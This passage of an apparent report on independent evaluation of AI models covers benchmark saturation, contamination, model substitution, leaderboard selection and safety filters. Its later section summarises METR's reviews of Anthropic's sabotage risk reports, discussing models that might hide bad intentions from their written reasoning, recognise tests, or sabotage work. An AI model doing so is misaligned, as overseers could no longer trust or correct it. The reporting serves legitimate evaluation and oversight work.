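Developers also differ in which tasks they leave out. OpenAI omitted 23 that would not run on its systems. Counting those as failures would lower GPT-4o's score from 33.2% to 31.7%, which would not change its rank. A different scaffold, however, could easily account for the three-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max.

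### What the image results suggest

Among the three models that accept images, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on Vals AI's image test, MMMU, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 and then GPT-4o. They rank in the same order on its science test, which contains no images. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the same order would be expected if much of an MMMU score came from knowledge and reasoning. Tasks that require little expertise are a better test of vision.

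CharXiv, a test on charts from scientific papers, partly separates reading a chart from reasoning about it. Its descriptive questions cover details visible on the chart, such as an axis label, while its reasoning questions require combining several parts of the chart. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o answered 85.3% of the descriptive questions and 52.7% of the reasoning questions correctly, so it had more trouble combining information from a chart than reading it.

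In March 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, set up a live stream in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the 1996 Game Boy game Pokémon Blue. According to the paper *Gemini 2.5*, the model could take occasional cues from the screen but struggled to use the pixels directly. Zhang's software therefore read the necessary information from the game's memory and passed it to the model as text.

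With that help, the model finished the game in 813 hours. A second run, during which Zhang did not change the software, took 406.5 hours. Copies of Gemini with special instructions also planned routes through mazes, up to 150 moves long. The planning worked when the model had the layout in text, so reading the screen seems to have been the main obstacle. This is closer to a case study than an experiment, because it covers only one game and Zhang repeatedly adjusted the set-up during the first run.

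Gemini 2.5 Pro did just as poorly on ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles chosen because the models of early 2025 could not solve them. *Gemini 2.5* reports a score of 4.5%, compared with 82.0% on MMMU. Choosing puzzles this way guarantees low scores, so the 4.5% doesn't measure how often Gemini misreads ordinary pictures, but it shows that a model can score high on MMMU and still fail at other visual tasks.

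These errors don't show how a model's vision is built. A wrong answer about a chart could come from shrinking the image before the model receives it, from using too few tokens for the detail, or from the network failing to use detail it received. Shrinking is a plausible cause for GPT-4o, given OpenAI's rule for large images. It probably didn't cause the Game Boy problem, because that screen has only 160 × 144 pixels. Blocky game graphics may have been rare in Gemini's training data.

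Researchers also can't tell from the errors whether a model has a vision encoder, since Ge and colleagues found that large models can make similar use of an image with or without one. They could narrow down the cause of the errors by asking a model the same question about an enlarged picture, a shrunken one and a written description. If only the description helped, the problem would lie in how the model takes in images, but several designs would still be possible.

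### Where the leading models stand in late 2026

GPQA Diamond no longer separates the best models. On Vals AI's leaderboard of 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first with 95.45%, and 26 models scored above 90%. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists an October run by Epoch AI in which Gemini 4 Argon reached 96.4%, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on GPQA Diamond. The test is still useful for comparing weaker models, and the 27-point gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro is far too large to be chance.

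Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's final MMMU-Pro ranking with 90.64%, and the top 12 models were within three points of one another, each with a margin of error of about one point. Human experts scored between 76.2% and 88.6% on the original MMMU. The best models therefore probably outperform most experts on this kind of question, although the two benchmarks' questions are not identical.

There is no late-2026 Video-MME result comparable with the two in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.3% in mid-2025, which already left little room for improvement, so the full test is unlikely to distinguish today's leading models well. The long videos, tested without subtitles, may remain useful for distinguishing models for longer.

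SWE-bench Verified has the highest scores and the most serious defects. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard in September 2026, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. In February of that year, OpenAI had published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks). In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the problem description, so a correct fix could still fail.

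A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, or contamination may have helped it. Either way, the 13 points above 83.6% are weak evidence of skill at repairing software. OpenAI no longer reports scores on this test and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. However, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken too.

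LMArena has no maximum score for models to reach, because it ranks them against each other. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Claude Fable 5 is first and Qwen3.8-Max second on LMArena's leaderboard for questions about images. The ranking reflects what users like, which may be flattery rather than accuracy.

Repeating the 2025 tests could give badly distorted results because Google redirects "gemini-2.5-pro" to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer model scored 94.4% on Vals AI's version of GPQA Diamond, almost 14 points more than the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

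## Limits on independent evaluation of closed models

Anyone with an API account can ask a closed model questions and grade its answers, but the developer knows what data the model was trained on, chooses which version replies and can withdraw it at any time. Testers of open-weight models mostly avoid the problems this causes, although the training data for those models is often secret too.

### Unknown training data

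Contamination inflates a score because the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. If a share $c$ of the questions leaked into the training data and the model gets all of those right, its expected score is

$$s = c + (1-c)\,p$$

where $p$ is its accuracy on questions it has never seen. A model that would get 60% of new questions right scores 68% if a fifth of the test leaked. With access to the training data, a tester could search for the leaked questions and leave them out. Without it, the usual remedy is to write new ones.

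*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, a system that automatically turns short passages from recent research papers into questions with four options. "Sequencing" questions ask for the right order of shuffled sentences, "cloze" questions ask which sentences fill the gaps in a passage, and "prediction" questions ask what comes next. The researchers use each set of questions for one round of testing and then publish it.

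Their 2025 set has 1,107 questions from eight fields. The table gives overall percentage scores with standard errors. It also gives approximate scores for each question type, calculated from the results by field.

| Model | All questions | Sequencing | Cloze | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 ± 1.5 | 46 | 28 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.2 ± 1.5 | 46 | 13 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 36.2 ± 1.5 | 42 | 17 | 47 |
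| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be due to chance, since the difference of 3.1 points has a standard error of about 2.1. Sonnet 4's five-point lead over GPT-4o is less likely to be due to chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, so its score can't reflect its ability. In their main experiments, the researchers limited each answer to 50 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons before it answers, so it probably ran out of tokens. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0.0% on the same set, but 43.2% on the third of the 2026 questions for which it returned any answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o also did worse than guessing on the cloze questions, perhaps because they started to explain their answers, so their overall scores may be too low as well.

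Liang and colleagues also estimate how far public benchmarks overstate a model's ability. In its simplest form, their "rugged score" is

$$R = \frac{2\,(\text{public} - \text{private})}{\text{public} + \text{private}}$$

so a model with 80% on a public test and 40% on a private one gets 0.67. The open-weight Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi models had the highest values, some of them above 1. This is weak evidence of contamination, because a private test that is simply harder also raises the score, and so does a model's failure to answer in the required format. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct got 13.4% on the 2025 questions, less than half the 29.6% of the 7-billion-parameter version, which looks more like a formatting problem than a lack of ability. The study did not test Qwen-Max.

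New questions also help only if their source text is newer than the model's training data. An earlier ArxivRoll set used papers from April to September 2024. GPT-4o's training data ends before then, but Claude Sonnet 4's runs to March 2025, so Sonnet 4 may have been trained on the papers whose sentences it had to put in order. A better test would use text published after every model in the comparison was released, and allow enough tokens for reasoning.

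### Models that change under the same name

The paid preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a date in its name, "03-25", which suggested that the model would stay the same. Google later redirected that name to the 6 May version. Some users said it did so silently, and one wrote that only Vertex, Google's cloud platform, still offered the original.

A model's answers can also get worse while its weights stay the same. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults that had degraded Claude's answers in August and early September. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for the million-token context window, affecting 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters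 into English answers, and a third, in a compiler, could make the software miss the most probable next token. Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand, and that its own evaluations had not clearly shown the problem.

It would have been hard for an outsider to measure. Suppose a fault hits 16% of requests and lowers accuracy on those from 80% to 60%. Average accuracy then falls from $p_1 = 0.8$ to $p_2 = 0.768$. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

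$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 2{,}600$$

answers from before the fault and as many again during it. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions.

The best a tester can do is run the same control questions at the start and end of a study, record the date and model snapshot of every request, and keep all the answers. This would probably reveal that the model was replaced if the two versions differ much, but it could still miss an intermittent fault.

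### Checking which model answers

An API reply usually includes the model's name, but this is only the provider's claim. Resellers have a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model, such as a smaller one or a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used open-weight models to test several ways of detecting such substitutions.

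Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. The models tested usually named their family and developer, but gave correct technical details, such as their parameter count, less than 5% of the time. An instruction in the system prompt could also make some of them claim to be Meta's Llama. Classifiers trained on writing style did no better than chance at distinguishing a quantised copy from the original, although such classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy in earlier research.

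A more careful method compares many answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy and from the service under test:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the trusted copy, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the service, and $k$ counts the positions where two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 30 positions on average, and answers from different sources match at 24. The result is 30 + 30 − 48 = 12. It should be close to zero if both sources run the same model. To check whether 12 is more than chance would produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates.

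A dishonest provider can weaken this test by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for a share $q$ of them, the formula implies that the measure is multiplied by $q^2$, so replacing one answer in five would reduce it from 12 to 0.48. Even without such mixing, the test detected 8-bit copies of the smaller models in fewer than a fifth of trials. The provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

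Token probabilities give a stronger check, but not every company supplies them. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI's API in March 2025 returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, while Anthropic's returned none.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose queries look like ordinary use, so a provider can't easily detect them. The test needs a local copy of the genuine model, so it can't be used on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

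*KBF* (2026) describes a method for detecting model substitutions that uses the developer's official API as the reference and compares which facts lie at the edge of each model's knowledge. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the seller money. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a genuine model, but that is too few checks to rule out occasional ones.

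A customer can compare a reseller's model with OpenAI's, but has no independent reference for checking OpenAI itself. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware, known as a trusted execution environment, as a possible solution. This hardware runs a program in isolation and can sign a statement identifying the software and data it loaded. In principle, a developer could use it to prove that today's weights are the same as last month's without revealing them, but only if the developer chose to adopt it.

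### Selective reporting on leaderboards

A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result will look better than one that tests a single version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on LMArena, using data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. The researchers found that the site let some companies test unreleased versions privately and withhold the scores. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also name Google, OpenAI and Amazon among the companies that benefited most.

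Singh and colleagues estimate from a simulation that choosing the best of ten versions raises the top rating by about 100 points, enough to turn an even match into one that the model wins 64% of the time. Luck alone is unlikely to have such a large effect. If ten equally good versions each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest should exceed the true value by only about 15 points. A gain of 100 points would have to come mostly from real differences in how much voters like the versions. Choosing the most popular version is reasonable if customers then get that version, but they point out that LMArena did not guarantee this.

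They also estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can train on this data. When the researchers increased the share of LMArena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions drawn from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena disputed the study, replying that developers are free to submit as many models as they like, that testing before release helps them find the version people prefer, and that the simulation was unrealistic. It also objected that the ArenaHard result does not measure performance on the live site. That objection is fair, since a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard and people vote on LMArena. But none of this is a strong reason to keep the other scores secret.

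The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared less often than its rivals. They mainly recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

This makes Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place and Qwen3-Max's third place weaker evidence than they seem, particularly because both ranks were for preview versions. An outside group that runs its own test on the public API avoids part of the problem, because it knows that customers could use the model it tested.

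### Safeguards that alter results

In 2026, several organisations found that they could not fully test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and the engineering of AI models. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, flagged prompts never reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log but not in the answer. API customers got a refusal unless they had chosen to have Opus 4.8 retry the prompt.

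The effect on a score could be very large. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI measured 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Anthropic's filters blocked, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither figure is Fable 5's own accuracy, but together they give a range for it. Assuming both scores come from the same answers, the 37.6-point difference comes from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the filters blocked at least 37.6% of the test. They can't have blocked more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 itself got 55.56% right. Its accuracy on the questions it was allowed to answer would therefore be between 89% and 100%.

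On Vals AI's overall index, which has fewer questions on such topics, the same choice made almost no difference (75.14% or 74.92%). Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of its tasks as a substitute, and the company included those answers in the score. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning test because Anthropic required customers to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

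The most informative remedy is to publish both scores, as Vals AI did. Developers could help by labeling each answer with the model that produced it. Refusals distorted results for the older models too, including the very low size estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 based on Li's factual questions.

### Findings that can no longer be repeated

Researchers can no longer repeat most published experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Claude Sonnet 4 has been retired and the name "Gemini 2.5 Pro" now redirects to another model. GPT-4o will be available for a few more weeks. The table shows what they can still repeat in December 2026.

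| Published result | Can researchers repeat it? |
|---|---|
| Effect of memory on sycophancy (Jain and colleagues) | Not for Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro; for GPT-4.1 Mini until 14 January 2027 |
| Size estimates from recall (Nikolić; Li) | Only for GPT-4o, until 14 January 2027 |
| Vals AI's benchmark scores | Only for GPT-4o, until 14 January 2027 |
| Signs of a diffusion decoder in GPT-4o's pictures (Yan and colleagues) | Not with new pictures from the ChatGPT of early 2025 |
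| Behaviour of the sycophantic GPT-4o update | Not since OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025 |

A cloud partner with its own retirement schedule may still offer Claude Sonnet 4, which would let evaluators repeat some tests. It is unclear whether even this is possible for the two Qwen-Max models of 2025.

Retiring one model can affect results on others. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judged which answers were sycophantic, and after 14 January nobody outside OpenAI will be able to use it to judge a new model. A different judge might give different rates, and researchers could not tell how much of the change came from the model.

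OpenAI announced the GPT-4o shutdown three months ahead, although it now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. It also says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. That could save a large study but is probably too expensive for most university groups. It is cheaper for researchers to publish every prompt and answer while the model is still running. Others can then check the scoring, though they can't ask the model new questions once it is shut down.

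### The developers' safety ratings

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each rated their model under the company's own safety framework.

| Model | Rating | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Medium | Medium for persuasion; low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | AI Safety Level 2 | One level below Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic placed at level 3 as a precaution |
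| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No critical capability level reached | Reached an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks |
| Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max | None in the launch announcements | – |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's ratings are not comparable. OpenAI's overall rating is the highest of four separate ratings, while Anthropic's level also determines which safeguards and security measures the company must use. GPT-4o's "Medium" rating therefore doesn't mean that it was more dangerous than Claude Sonnet 4.

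Outsiders could check parts of these judgements. OpenAI gave testers early versions of GPT-4o, and any customer could try published hacking exercises or biology questions on the released models. But customers test a model with its safeguards on, so when it refuses, they can't tell whether it could have answered without the safeguards. Developers can test versions without safety training, and only they know how close a private result came to the threshold.

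### What METR could check with special access

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has seen more of a developer's evidence than most outsiders. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but did not assess Claude Sonnet 4. Part of the argument was that Opus 4 was too unreliable at long, complex tasks. This probably applies to Sonnet 4 too, since Anthropic described it as less capable in most areas.

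METR read the unredacted report, an internal review, and sample data from the tests behind the Claude 4 system card. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability.

One of METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that it might not have been. An outsider with only an API account could not have discovered this.

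METR could not directly verify the estimates it received of how much more computation went into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It planned to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not publish Anthropic's answers, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, though it made no changes.

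METR disagreed mainly about what the tests could rule out. It thought Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad goals, or to recognise a test, without mentioning it in its reasoning. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited, but that reason gets weaker as models improve.

Later reviews were more critical. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from the company's models automating research was very low.

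The October 2026 review covered newer models than the one a year earlier, and its reviewers had much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

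In November, METR drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions mattered to METR's findings.

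Google, Meta and OpenAI have accepted similar scrutiny to Anthropic by taking part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents that companies use internally. The pilot led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. None of these reviews independently rates GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen-Max.

### When behavioural tests are enough

Many users could reasonably say they don't need to know how a model works. A company that wants to extract dates from invoices can try three models on 500 of its own invoices and count the errors. The invoices are private, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data, and the company can repeat the test whenever the provider announces a change. None of this requires knowing whether a model has 16 experts per layer or none. The same reasoning favours counting refusals as failures, since a customer can't use an answer the model could give but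 doesn't.

The argument is right for questions about how well a current service does a particular job, what it costs and how fast it is. It also holds for faults common enough to show up in a test. Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy in 11 models without needing to know how the developers built them.

Behavioural tests work much less well for rare failures. If a model makes no dangerous mistake in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At a million conversations a day, that would be 3,000 dangerous mistakes. The estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which METR was not willing to assume about Opus 4.

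Evaluators can't settle some questions about a model's training from its answers alone. A high score on an old public benchmark could come from skill or from memorization, and a fluent summary of a novel doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on the book. Evaluators would need to search the training data to find out, and that access would be far more useful here than knowing the parameter count.
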